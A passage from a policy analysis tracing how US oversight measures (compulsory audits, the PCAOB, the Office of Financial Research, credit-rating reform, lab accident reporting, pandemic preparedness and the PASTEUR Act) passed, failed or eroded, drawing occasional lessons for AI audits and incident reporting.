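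The final law dropped the compulsory system. Hospitals may instead send reports to private "patient safety organizations", which analyse them and advise on improvements. Lawyers generally cannot obtain the reports or use them in court, although a patient who sues can still get the ordinary medical records. The public doesn't see individual hospitals' reports. Hospitals gained legal protection without accepting any duty in return, which made this bargain more one-sided than the one over vaccines.

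Its results have been modest. The health department did not finish the detailed rules until late 2008. In 2019 the department's inspector general reported that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. That is substantial participation for a voluntary scheme, but the favorable ratings came from hospitals that had chosen to use the service.

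The inspector general also measured harm directly by reviewing the records of samples of older and disabled patients covered by Medicare. Hospital care caused some harm to 27% of the sampled patients in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018. The studies' methods differ somewhat, and the second rate might have been higher without the law. Still, a large improvement should have shown up in these figures, and it did not.

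The 2005 law therefore had organized support. Hospitals, their accreditor and other health-care groups wanted protected reporting, and Congress gave it to them. A famous report and an alarming number supported the compulsory system, but no group with comparable influence insisted on it when Congress chose between the two.

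## How did financial oversight without a strong lobby become law?

Honest company accounts protect everyone who owns shares, but a small investor has too little at stake to lobby for them. Congress nevertheless made companies hire independent auditors in the 1930s, created a board to inspect the auditors in 2002, and set up an office in 2010 to track what financial firms owe one another. All three laws followed a crash or a scandal. Accountants wanted the audit requirement but fought the inspection board. The 2010 office had hardly any organized supporters except a group of volunteers.

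### Compulsory audits, 1933 and 1934

Before 1933, no federal law required public companies to have their accounts audited, but most large ones did. The New York Stock Exchange had asked newly listed companies for audits since April 1932, and by 1933 independent accountants audited at least 85% of the companies on the exchange. O'Connor (2006) suggests in *Strengthening Auditor Independence* that companies used these voluntary audits to attract investors and avoid government intervention.

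After the crash of 1929, the Senate banking committee investigated Wall Street. Its counsel, Ferdinand Pecora, used subpoenas to make even the rich and powerful hand over information, according to the Levin Center's *Ferdinand Pecora and the 1929 Stock Market Crash* (2025). In the spring of 1933, the committee also considered a bill to make companies disclose their finances before they sold securities to the public. Early drafts called for government employees to audit a company's statements only if they looked doubtful, according to Fritz, who curated a history of accounting standards for the SEC Historical Society.

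Colonel Arthur Carter, president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants, asked the committee to require private auditors instead. He argued that they already knew their clients' businesses and would be quicker and cheaper. One senator asked why the government couldn't hire five or six hundred of them. Carter doubted that they would leave their practices and added that Washington would need more buildings for them. Senator Thomas Gore pointed out that the crash had happened despite the voluntary audits. Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the auditors, and Carter replied that their conscience did.

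The senators gave little thought to the choice between private and government auditors. Wiesen (1978) found in *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* that the senators repeated questions Carter had already answered, and that the chairman hurried him along after fewer than eight pages of testimony. They hardly discussed the main advantage of government auditors, which was that the companies being audited would not pay the auditors directly.

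The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later credited Carter with changing the committee's mind, and the Senate rewrote its bill as he had asked. But the House version prevailed in the final negotiations, according to *Securities Regulation*. James Landis, Benjamin Cohen and Thomas Corcoran had drafted that version over a few days in April, modeling it on British company law. O'Connor thinks they may simply have copied the audit requirement along with the other provisions. It is therefore uncertain how much Carter's testimony influenced the law that President Roosevelt signed on 27 May 1933.

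In Britain, shareholders elected a company's auditor. The American act required an "independent" accountant but didn't define the word or specify who would hire and fire him, and company boards ended up making those decisions. The drafters could hardly have copied the British rule, because the states made company law. Today's AI laws, which let developers choose their own verifiers, have the same weakness.

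The 1933 act applied only when a company sold new securities to the public. A second bill, introduced on 10 February 1934, covered the stock exchanges and required listed companies to report every year. The first act had caught business off guard, but Richard Whitney, the president of the New York Stock Exchange, organized a campaign against the second, as the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days* recounts. The House passed the bill by 281 votes to 84 on 4 May (Voteview, *73rd Congress > House > Vote 102*). The Press Association's *Gambling in Stocks* reported that the Senate followed on 12 May by 62 to 13, despite protests from almost every exchange in the country. As a concession, the law softened the 1933 act's penalties. It also left the new SEC to decide whether annual reports needed an audit. The SEC required audits, which O'Connor compares to giving the accounting profession an annuity.

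The new business was probably modest at first. The exchange listed 1,157 companies, so no more than about 170 of them lacked an independent auditor. Carter had put the average fee at around $600 a year, so those companies would have brought the whole profession roughly $100,000 a year, though large companies paid more and the 1933 act also covered companies not on the exchange. The accountants cared at least as much about gaining the standing that lawyers, doctors and British chartered accountants already had.

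The guaranteed market helped the accounting firms grow into a powerful industry. By 2001 Arthur Andersen alone had 85,000 employees and $9.3 billion in revenue. O'Connor argues that once audits were compulsory, having one no longer set a careful company apart, so audits became a routine product that firms sold cheaply to win consulting work. He had seen this while working as a lawyer on a matter for one of the big firms. He admits, though, that he found no hard evidence that voluntary audits ever made it cheaper for companies to raise money. In the recorded fights of the following decades, the firms mostly defended their freedom to supervise themselves.

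### A board to inspect the auditors, 2002

In 1938, managers at the drug company McKesson & Robbins were found to have hidden a theft by inventing about $20 million of inventory and unpaid customer bills. The company's auditor, Price Waterhouse, had not inspected the inventory. It said that the profession's rules didn't require this and that the company's president, who led the fraud, had set the scope of the audit. Charles Niemeier, a member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), observed in a 2007 speech, *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, that the profession made such checks compulsory but did nothing about managers' influence over audits. As a PCAOB member, Niemeier had an interest in showing that earlier arrangements had failed.

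Congress came closer to acting in the 1970s, after the Penn Central railroad collapsed and the public learned that many companies had been bribing foreign officials. Senator Lee Metcalf and Representative John Moss each investigated the accounting profession. The accountants' national institute responded by offering an alternative to legislation. Firms would review one another's work, and a Public Oversight Board, funded largely by the profession and without legal powers, would oversee the reviews. John Burton, the SEC's chief accountant, expected "mutual back scratching". In 25 years the reviews never produced an adverse or qualified report on a major firm. Arthur Andersen passed its review even after its client Enron had admitted to accounting errors.

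In 2000 the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, tried to limit the consulting that accounting firms could sell to companies they audited. The firms gathered support in Congress, according to the Cato Institute, and Congress rebuffed him. His successor, Harvey Pitt, had worked as a lawyer for all the major firms, according to FindLaw's *The Enron Collapse and Auditor Independence*.

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Andersen, had earned more from it for consulting and other services than for the audit. In January 2002 SEC chairman Harvey Pitt proposed a new private oversight body without consulting the existing one, the Public Oversight Board, and all five of the board's members resigned. On 24 April the House voted 334 to 90 to pass a bill from Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican, that would have created an oversight body under the SEC and banned some consulting. The White House,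 Pitt and the accounting profession supported it, but Democrats and investor advocates considered it toothless, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*.

Paul Sarbanes, a Maryland Democrat, was preparing a tougher bill in the Senate. He chaired the banking committee only because Senator Jim Jeffords had left the Republican Party in 2001, which gave the Democrats a majority. The previous chairman, Phil Gramm, championed deregulation, and his wife sat on Enron's board. Sarbanes's staff organized ten hearings with 39 witnesses. They drafted the bill with an informal group of advisers that included Levitt, former Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker, and several former SEC officials who had dealt with the same problems for years.

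Nearly the whole accounting profession opposed the bill. Sarbanes canceled a committee vote planned for 21 May because he would have lost it. He then won over Mike Enzi, a Wyoming Republican and the Senate's only accountant, who had been carrying proposals between the senators and the firms. Late on 17 June, Enzi obtained two concessions. Parts of the new board's inspection reports would stay confidential, and so would its disciplinary cases until a firm had exhausted its appeals to the SEC. The committee approved the bill the next day by 17 votes to 4. But Senate leaders had no time to take it up before September, and its supporters feared that public anger would have faded by then.

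On 25 June the telephone company WorldCom announced that it had overstated its earnings by more than $3.8 billion. The Senate took up the bill on 8 July, adopted 13 amendments that all strengthened it, and passed it 97–0 a week later. The two chambers' negotiators kept most of Sarbanes's text. On 25 July the House approved the final version 423–3 and the Senate 99–0. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July, 35 days after WorldCom's announcement.

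The SEC Historical Society concludes that Oxley's bill would probably have been the basis for reform if the scandals had stopped at Enron. One of Sarbanes's lawyers read the WorldCom headline and thought the battle was over, and Oxley's chief aide realized that his side had lost its leverage. This is fairly good evidence that WorldCom changed the outcome, though share prices were also falling steeply and elections were approaching. WorldCom does not explain the contents of Sarbanes's bill, which the committee had approved a week earlier.

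The act set up a regular system of inspection:

1. A firm must register with the PCAOB before it audits a public company.
2. The board inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies every year, and smaller ones at least every three years.
3. Inspectors choose particular audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work.
4. The board publishes a report on the failings it found in those audits. It keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months.
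5. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. The firm can appeal to the SEC.

The board has five full-time members, of whom only two may be certified public accountants. Public companies fund it through compulsory fees in proportion to their stock-market value. Sarbanes objected to the older arrangement, in which bodies that set accounting standards had to ask for money, "tin cup" in hand, from the companies their rules would affect. When an international standards body asked Enron for $500,000, Enron's chief accounting officer wanted to know whether the money would bring access to the people in charge. Under the act, companies still pay their own auditors, but independent directors hire them.

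*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) provides the best evidence on the board's effects. Companies came under the new oversight at different times, depending on when their financial year ended and when the board inspected their auditor. The study uses these differences to separate the effect of oversight from other changes in the market. Once the oversight applied, investors responded more strongly to a company's earnings news, and trading rose more when companies filed their annual reports. Investors evidently trusted the figures more, though the study doesn't directly measure whether the audits caught more errors.

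### Data on who owes what to whom, 2010

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers was failing in September 2008, officials did not know which other firms would suffer if they let it fail. The day after it failed, losses on Lehman's debt left a $64.8 billion money market fund unable to repay its investors in full, and investors rushed to withdraw money from similar funds. During those days, the Treasury secretary learned how much trouble the insurer AIG was in. AIG had promised to cover losses on $441 billion of mortgage securities. Officials couldn't tell which firms would fail if AIG did, so they rescued it.

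A regulator who looks at one firm at a time will miss this kind of danger. Suppose Bank A has $6 billion of capital to absorb losses. It has lent $1 billion to a failing firm and $7 billion to Bank B. Bank B has $3 billion of capital and has lent the failing firm $4 billion. If the lenders recover nothing, A can absorb its $1 billion direct loss, but B's $4 billion loss exceeds its capital. When B fails, A loses another $7 billion and fails too. A regulator looking only at A's books would see the loan to B, but not that B was in danger.

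Banks have the same problem. In 1998, one investment bank put more than $150 million into the rescue of a hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management, although it stood to lose only about $100 million if the fund failed. The bank did not know how much its trading partners would lose.

In 2009 a group of academics, regulators and people from the financial industry formed the Committee to Establish the National Institute of Finance. They wanted a public body that would collect this information. Two founding members, the former housing-finance regulator Allan Mendelowitz and the statistician John Liechty, testified to the Senate in February 2010. *The National Institute of Finance* (Mendelowitz and Liechty, 2010) states that the group had raised no money and that its members paid the few expenses themselves. Six winners of the Nobel prize in economics supported the group, according to FOW's *Ce-Nif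 hails Dodd-Frank transaction reporting rules*.

Senator Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat on the banking committee, introduced the idea as a bill on 4 February 2010. According to Hamilton (2010), in *Senator Reed Sponsors Legislation Creating Executive Agency to Collect Data*, the reasoning was that a regulator of risks to the whole financial system would be useless without standard tools for measuring them. The House had already passed a reform bill that created a council to watch for such risks, but the council had no permanent staff and no specific power to collect the data.

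Banks, hedge funds and insurers would have reported their transactions and positions to the proposed institute, showing what each firm had bought, sold, lent or insured, and with whom. Mendelowitz and Liechty cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that standard records would cut firms' operating costs by 20% to 30%. Such savings would easily pass Olson's test for a commercial backer, yet there is little sign that banks campaigned for the institute. They may have doubted the estimate, or not wanted to show the government every trade.

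Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner strongly opposed the idea of an Office of Financial Research, according to Better Markets' *The Disappointing Office of Financial Research* (2014), which credits Reed and Senator Mark Warner with getting it into law. The Senate included a version in its reform bill. A-Team Insight's *Wall Street Reform Bill Debate to Cover Office of Financial Research* noted that the plan had largely gone unnoticed until the two chambers met to settle their differences. The chambers were fighting over much larger matters. The House approved the Dodd-Frank Act by 237 votes to 192 on 30 June, and the Senate approved it by 60 to 39 on 15 July. President Obama signed it on 21 July.

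The sponsors had asked for an independent agency. The new Office of Financial Research instead became part of the Treasury, where it supplies data and analysis to the council of regulators, as Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research* explains. Even so, it can require financial firms to submit data, and its director can issue a subpoena after finding in writing that the office needs the information and coordinating with the firm's main regulator. The Federal Reserve paid for the first two years. After that, the money came from a levy on the largest banks, initially those with at least $50 billion in assets, and on other financial firms under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

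Before anyone can add up a company's debts, they have to recognize the company in different firms' records. If three banks list the same borrower as "Smith Holdings", "Smith Hldgs Ltd" and "SHL", a computer will treat it as three borrowers. The office therefore helped regulators in other countries develop the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code unique to each legal entity. The G20 governments endorsed a global system in 2012, and an official from the office became the first chair of the international committee that oversees it. The code only identifies the parties to a deal, so regulators still have to collect the amounts.

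It is hard to establish how much the volunteers contributed, because much of the evidence comes from them or from trade journalists who interviewed them. The office's design is stronger evidence of their influence. The act gave the office separate centres for data and research, as the committee had proposed, and the House bill had contained nothing similar. The committee probably supplied the plan, and Reed and Warner got it into the law.

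### What helped the three laws pass

| | Compulsory audits, 1933–34 | Accounting oversight board, 2002 | Office of Financial Research, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | The 1929 crash and the Pecora hearings | Enron, then WorldCom | The 2008 financial crisis |
| Finished text | Drafted in days, but with older bills and British law to copy | Approved in committee a week before WorldCom | A separate bill five months before the final law |
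| Expert sponsor | Landis, Cohen and Corcoran, with Carter arguing for private auditors | Sarbanes, his staff and former regulators | Reed and the volunteer committee |
| Larger bill | Yes, on selling and trading securities | No, the board was the centre of its own bill | Yes, the Dodd-Frank Act |
| Money from outside annual appropriations | Companies pay their auditors | Fees on public companies | A levy on large financial firms |

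Because all three laws passed, the best check on which of these features mattered is to look at earlier attempts that failed. Members of Congress introduced securities bills in 1919, 1920 and 1922, and none became law, so a finished bill was not enough. The scandals of the 1970s led to hearings but no new oversight law for auditors, which suggests that a crisis was not enough either. However, the accountants' promise to supervise themselves may have mattered as much as the lack of an agreed bill. In 2002 Congress had a bill and a crisis within a week of each other, which fits the idea that a law needs both, though this is only one case.

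The value of an expert sponsor is harder to test, since every bill has a sponsor and people tend to remember successful sponsors as skilful. Jeffords's change of party allows an unusual comparison because it was unrelated to auditing, yet it replaced Gramm, a committee chairman who opposed regulation, with one who wanted it. The committee then produced a much stronger bill than the House had. Without the switch, Gramm would have decided whether the Senate considered such a bill.

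Being part of a larger bill mattered most for the Office of Financial Research. Few voters had heard of the gap it was meant to fill. As with the toxic chemicals inventory, opponents could have stopped it only by defeating the whole bill. The accounting board didn't need this help because the scandals were about auditing itself. But being in a large bill also made the office harder to protect from changes. The negotiators could move it into the Treasury, whose secretary had opposed it, and its few supporters were in no position to hold up financial reform over the move.

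There is little evidence that guaranteed funding won votes for any of the three laws. It made it easier to say that taxpayers would not pay, and it meant the new bodies did not have to ask Congress for money every year. But the levy did not protect the Office of Financial Research from the Treasury, and the first Trump administration gutted the office's funding, according to American Banker's *Senior Democrat calls for reinvigoration of post-Dodd Frank research office*.

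## Which comparable measures failed, and why?

The 2010 law that created the Office of Financial Research left out a stricter measure the Senate had voted for, which would have stopped banks from choosing the agencies that rated their securities. The final law ordered a study instead. General reporting of laboratory accidents and steady money for pandemic preparedness have fared little better, despite repeated official warnings. A bill to pay for new antibiotics has been stuck since 2020, even though drug companies, many doctors and patient groups support it.

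### Credit ratings

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. Banks that packaged mortgages into securities hired an agency to rate each security, and could go to a competitor if they expected a better rating there. During the housing boom, the agencies gave their top rating to thousands of securities backed by risky mortgages, and later had to downgrade many of them.

Senator Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, proposed a board under the SEC that would pick the agency for each security's first rating. The bank would still pay for the rating but could no longer choose the agency. Investors would hold most of the board's seats, and the securities industry and the rating agencies would also be represented, according to CNNMoney's *Senate moves to curb ratings agency conflicts* (2010). His proposal is the closest precedent for a rule barring AI developers from choosing their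 own verifiers.

The Senate adopted the amendment by 64 votes to 35 on 13 May 2010, according to *Amendment Ending Credit Rating Conflicts of Interests Passes Senate* (2010), from the office of Senator Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican who co-sponsored it. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 146* lists 11 Republicans in favour and four Democrats against. The idea also had some organized advocates. The think tank Demos had proposed a clearinghouse for ratings in December 2009, according to its *Senate Votes to Clean Up Credit Ratings Market*, and Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the vote in *AFR Applauds Senate for Bringing Truth to Credit Ratings* (2010). Both organizations had many other demands for the same bill.

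Chris Dodd, the Connecticut Democrat in charge of the bill, opposed the amendment. According to a news report quoted by Daily Kos, he thought the idea had merit but needed more study in case it had unintended consequences for the financial industry. Standard & Poor's, one of the largest rating agencies, argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to compete or improve their methods. Investors might also mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement and do less checking themselves.

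A harder problem is how the board would know which agencies deserved more work. Suppose a careful agency and a careless one each rate 500 securities as very safe, and 0.1% of the first group and 0.2% of the second default each year. After ten years the board would expect five defaults from the careful agency and ten from the careless one, a gap that luck alone could easily produce. The board could look at downgrades as well as defaults, or simply assign work at random. Random assignment would not reward accuracy, but it would still remove the reward for leniency, which had done the damage. So the objections were better reasons to design the board carefully than to have no board.

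The agencies' predicted losses were small, but could still justify the $10 million campaign in the earlier example. An analyst quoted in *No Franken-scare for Moody's* (Barr, 2010) predicted that Moody's and Standard & Poor's would each lose only about $16 million in revenue, because the market for these securities had collapsed. The agencies would lose far more if the market recovered.

The House bill contained no such board. When the two chambers negotiated the final text, they told the SEC to study the matter for up to two years. It was then supposed to set up an assignment system, with Franken's plan as the default, but only as it judged "necessary or appropriate". The staff's report came out in December 2012, five months late. The law firm Orrick summarized its three options:

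- an assignment system
- changes to an existing rule that lets other agencies see the data given to the one the bank hired, so that they can publish ratings nobody ordered
- new ways of paying for ratings.

The SEC's report to Congress on assigned credit ratings endorsed none of the options it considered, as the Center for Financial Stability's *SEC Issues Special Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* noted. The report recommended a roundtable, which the SEC held in May 2013. The SEC tightened its other rules for rating agencies in 2014 but never created an assignment system.

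The board failed without any member of Congress having to vote openly against it. Senators had backed it while the public was furious with Wall Street. By the time the SEC had to decide, the anger had faded, but the affected companies still had staff to attend meetings and write comments. The deadline for the study did little to help because there was no deadline for the rule.

### Laboratory accidents

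The United States has no general mandatory system for reporting accidents in biological laboratories. It has several partial ones.

| Rules | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent regulations | Laboratories registered to hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins | Theft, loss or release |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines | Institutions with NIH support for genetic-engineering research | Significant accidents and illnesses in that research |
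| Workplace safety rules | Most private employers | Deaths, hospital admissions and a few severe injuries |

Suppose a worker at a privately funded laboratory catches ordinary tuberculosis from a sample and recovers at home. Tuberculosis is not on the select agent list, and the sample was not genetically engineered. A doctor would report the disease to the health authorities, but the laboratory would not have to tell any federal agency how the accident happened, so other laboratories could not learn from it.

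In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, recommended a way to share lessons from reported accidents among high-containment laboratories. A federal task force proposed a new reporting system the same year. In 2014 the CDC may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox at an NIH site. A federal advisory panel then recommended a reporting system again. Both the task force and the panel wanted reporting to be voluntary and free of punishment, so neither proposal would have created a general duty to report accidents.

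The main federal action in 2025 was President Trump's order in May to pause funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which can make pathogens more harmful. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write a new policy, a deadline the office missed. It also called for a way to make institutions report such research. A public list of risky projects would be useful, but it would not reveal how often something went wrong in them, or in the much larger number of ordinary laboratories.

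No organized group seems to have a reason to champion the reporting of laboratory accidents. The workers at risk are few and scattered, and everyone else would benefit only by avoiding an outbreak that may never happen. Universities and companies would bear the paperwork and embarrassment. The GAO also found that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories existed, so even complete reports would not have given an accident rate. Covid-19 drew enormous attention to laboratory safety, but people disagreed about whether an accident had caused the pandemic. That may be why it did less for routine reporting than thalidomide did for drug regulation, where the cause of the harm was not in dispute.

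### Pandemic preparedness

Funding for preparedness tends to rise after an emergency and then fall. The CDC's main emergency preparedness grants to state and local health departments rose to about $940 million in 2002, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters. By 2020 they had fallen to $675 million, according to the nonprofit Trust for America's Health, and inflation had reduced their value further. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed a $65 billion program to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress never funded it.

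The main preparedness law, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, dates from 2006. Congress renewed it in 2013 and 2019 but let important parts lapse in September 2023. Programs could continue as long as Congress funded them each year, but without the same long-term authority. In December 2024, party leaders put a renewal into a large spending deal. Donald Trump, then president-elect, and Elon Musk attacked the deal, and Congress passed a much shorter bill without the renewal. The toxic chemicals inventory had become law in 1986 as part of a large bill, but the preparedness renewal failed because the large bill containing it collapsed.

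Voters may be part of the reason preparedness is neglected. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in about 3,100 US counties from 1988 to 2004. It followed each county over time, so permanent differences between counties could not explain the results, and it allowed for national swings.

| | Relief after a disaster | Preparedness |
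|---|---|---|
| Average federal spending, 1985–2004 | $3.05 billion a year | $195 million a year |
| Spending per person in the three years before the 1988 election | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| Spending per person in the three years before the 2004 election | $68.18 | $0.53 |
| Effect on the president's party | More votes | No detectable effect |

(The preparedness figures leave out grants to fire departments, which grew mainly because of terrorism. With them, the 2004 figure is $3.55.)

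When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, at roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending gained the party no votes, even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term.

Yet preparedness was the better investment. Healy and Malhotra worked out its value like this:

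1. If a county received 1% more preparedness money over two presidential terms, its disaster damage in the next term was 0.105% lower.
2. Damage nationwide averaged $47 billion a term, so 0.105% of it is about $49.4 million.
3. Preparedness spending over two terms averaged $670 million, so 1% of it is $6.7 million.
4. Each extra dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single term (49.4 / 6.7).
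5. The benefits continue in later terms, but they shrink as flood walls wear out, and future savings are worth less than present ones. With 6% annual wear and 4% interest, the total is about $15.

The $15 is a rough figure, since the margin of error in the first step alone gives a range of about $3 to $27. It is also an average for projects that the government chose to fund. If officials picked the most urgent ones first, the next project on the list would save less. But preparedness would be worth its cost even near the bottom of the range.

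The study also found that relief payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, won votes for the president's party, but relief money for shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not. This fits Olson's theory better than the idea that voters are simply short-sighted. Voters seem to reward benefits they receive personally, and preparedness rarely provides those.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, and 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had or had not increased each kind of spending, and were told that the increases meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Increasing prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing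 relief spending. A second survey in 2023 again found strong support for prevention, for both natural disasters and disease outbreaks.

They also looked at real votes. Since 1990, state legislatures had put 11 measures solely about disaster preparedness on general-election ballots, and voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums. The difference means little with only 11 cases, but voters plainly did not reject preparedness when it was on the ballot.

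Both studies can be right. The surveys told people exactly what each governor had spent, whereas in a real election hardly anyone knows what a president spent on flood control, and it is relief that gets on the news. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention, which would give them little reason to publicize the prevention they do fund. On this reading, the public approves of prevention spending, but its approval has no effect because nobody tells voters about the spending, as an organized group normally would.

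### Antibiotics, where the backers exist

The PASTEUR Act has the organized support that laboratory reporting lacks. Doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve to keep bacteria from becoming resistant to them, so a valuable new drug may hardly sell. Most large companies have left antibiotic development, and several smaller ones have gone bankrupt after getting a drug approved.

Under the bill, the government would pay for access to a drug, however much of it doctors use. A contract would be worth $75 million to $300 million a year for up to ten years, minus the company's net revenue from the drug, according to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Bennet, Young, Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan PASTEUR Act to Fight Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026). One drug could therefore cost taxpayers up to $3 billion.

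The same announcement includes statements of support from the biotechnology industry's main lobby, the Infectious Diseases Society of America and the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation. In a letter published by NORD (2022), the coalition of rare-disease patients, groups ranging from emergency doctors to cattle veterinarians asked Congress to pass the bill. The infectious-disease society also helped the sponsors rewrite the bill for 2026. AMR.Solutions' *PASTEUR v2.0 reintroduced in the US Congress* (2026), a newsletter by an executive at an antifungal drug company, credits a wider group of supporters that had earlier organized a day of lobbying.

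The updated PASTEUR Act was meant to answer doubts in Congress. Some members found the payment scheme too complicated and worried that the health department would have too much freedom to decide who got contracts, according to *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development*, from CIDRAP, a research center at the University of Minnesota. The new version scores each drug on innovation, benefit to patients and benefit to public health. A drug needs a minimum score to qualify, and a higher score brings a larger contract.

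The bill has never had a floor vote in either chamber. Its sponsors reintroduced it in the House in February 2026 and in the Senate in June, and it went to committees both times. In testimony to the Finance Committee in August, Luther (2026) was still urging senators to pass it. That month, two other senators introduced a smaller bill to support clinical trials of antibiotics (CIDRAP, *Lawmakers seek to boost new antibiotic development*).

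Several things could explain why a broad coalition has achieved so little in six years:

- **Cost.** The bill needs billions of dollars in visible federal spending, whereas the Orphan Drug Act relied on a tax credit and higher drug prices.
- **Weak beneficiaries.** The small companies that need the contracts most have little money for lobbying. The large ones could afford a campaign, but most no longer make antibiotics.
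- **Divided experts.** Brad Spellberg, an infectious-disease specialist, called the bill a taxpayer bailout of a "foundering" industry in KFF Health News' *Is Legislation to Safeguard Americans Against Superbugs a Boondoggle or Breakthrough?*. In 2022 a group of physicians and researchers asked senators to keep it out of the annual defence bill, according to Doctors for America's *Leading Health Experts Send Letter to Congress Urging the PASTEUR Act’s Exclusion* (2022). The medical charity MSF (2024) would rather have public or nonprofit laboratories develop the drugs, at what it expects would be a much lower cost.
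- **No sudden disaster.** Resistant infections kill an estimated 35,000 Americans a year, but one at a time.

The experts disagree even about what counts as evidence. When Merck withdrew Recarbrio, a newer antibiotic, from sale in the US in 2026, the head of an antibiotic investment fund linked the decision to the broken antibiotic market. Spellberg replied that the drug was no better than its competitors and "was never going to be used", according to CIDRAP's *Merck pulls antibiotic for multidrug-resistant infections from US market*.

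The idea is workable. Britain already pays for some antibiotics by subscription, and the European Union adopted a pharmaceutical reform on 25 November 2026 that includes a voluntary version. Two days later, the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026) asked the German government to put it into practice.

PASTEUR therefore shows that a measure can pass the first two parts of the test for a missing backer and still not become law. Its supporters have had to find money as well as votes. AI audits and incident reports would cost the government far less, so the precedent is less discouraging for them than it may seem.

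### The failures nobody remembers

The eight public-health and financial laws in the earlier comparisons all passed. Looking only at successes creates selection bias, which means that the choice of cases distorts the conclusion. Suppose reformers propose 100 safety measures, 90 of them after a crisis. Nine of those 90 become law, as does one of the other ten. A historian who studies only the ten laws will find that nine followed a crisis and may conclude that a crisis is the key to success. The historian would have to count the 90 failures to see that the chance of passing was 10% with or without a crisis.

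Failures are hard to count because most leave few records. People can still study the Franken amendment because it won a recorded vote and embarrassed the agency that ignored it. A recommendation that never became a bill may appear only in the appendix of an old report. The failures described here are unusually prominent, so they probably had more support than the typical abandoned proposal.

Baumgartner's *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) offers a fairer sample. His team questioned lobbyists chosen at random from federal disclosure records, with more weight on the most active organizations. This produced 98 issues, many of them obscure, which the team followed from 1999 to 2002, whatever happened to them.

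Policy had not changed on about 70% of the issues in the study after two years, or on about 60% after four. When it did change, the change was more often large than small. Policy therefore usually stays the same even when somebody is paid to try to change it. The study left out measures without a lobbyist, which presumably do worse, though nobody has measured by how much.

Persistence also seems to help a little. Of the issues still stuck after two years, about one in seven moved in the next two. But someone has to keep working on a measure for that long, and a measure without a constituency may lose its only champion when a senator retires or an official changes jobs.

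## What happens to such measures after they pass?

A measure that no organized group defends remains vulnerable after it becomes law. The Office of Financial Research has lost more than 60% of its staff since the start of 2025, and a government department ended the Cyber Safety Review Board with a memo. Measures whose beneficiaries will fight for them have lasted better, although those beneficiaries have also blocked useful changes.

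### Patashnik's theory

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to "general-interest" reforms after Congress passed them. Such reforms are made for the public as a whole, usually without powerful groups behind them. His cases included taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation and government purchasing. Most of the reforms lost much of their force, according to a review by Kelman (2008), *How to sustain reforms*. Sometimes Congress left a reform on the books but passed new policies that defeated its purpose, which Patashnik calls "smothering".

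Airline deregulation lasted because it changed who had a stake in the rules. Until 1978 a federal board decided which airlines could fly which routes. Congress then let airlines choose their own routes and later abolished the board, which had been the old system's main advocate inside government. Some of the airlines that had gained most from regulation went bankrupt, and new ones appeared. Airlines also spent heavily on route networks that would lose much of their value if the government took control again. Within a few years, hardly anyone with money or influence wanted the old system back.

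The purchasing reforms of the 1990s are a mixed case. They gave officials more freedom to buy what worked best, and they won support from career staff and from technology companies new to government work. But the old interest groups remained, and members of Congress still gained more from exposing a purchasing scandal than from defending flexible rules. Kelman, who helped lead the reforms, agreed with nearly all of Patashnik's analysis.

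*How long do policy changes matter?*, a study mainly of US state referendums, found no evidence that policies create their own support over time. It suggests that they last because people stop thinking about an issue once the vote is over. This indifference may help an obscure measure survive, but it protects a rule better than an office, because a ban stays in force until somebody repeals it, while an office needs money, staff and a director every year.

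### The Office of Financial Research

Open attempts to abolish the Office of Financial Research, which collects data on risks across the financial system, have all failed. The House passed a bill to eliminate it in 2017, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced others in 2019, 2021 and 2023, according to Brookings. In 2025 House Republicans tried to cut nearly all its funding through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill. They used reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority if its provisions are mainly about the budget. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that the funding cut did not qualify. It would have needed 60 votes, which ended the attempt.

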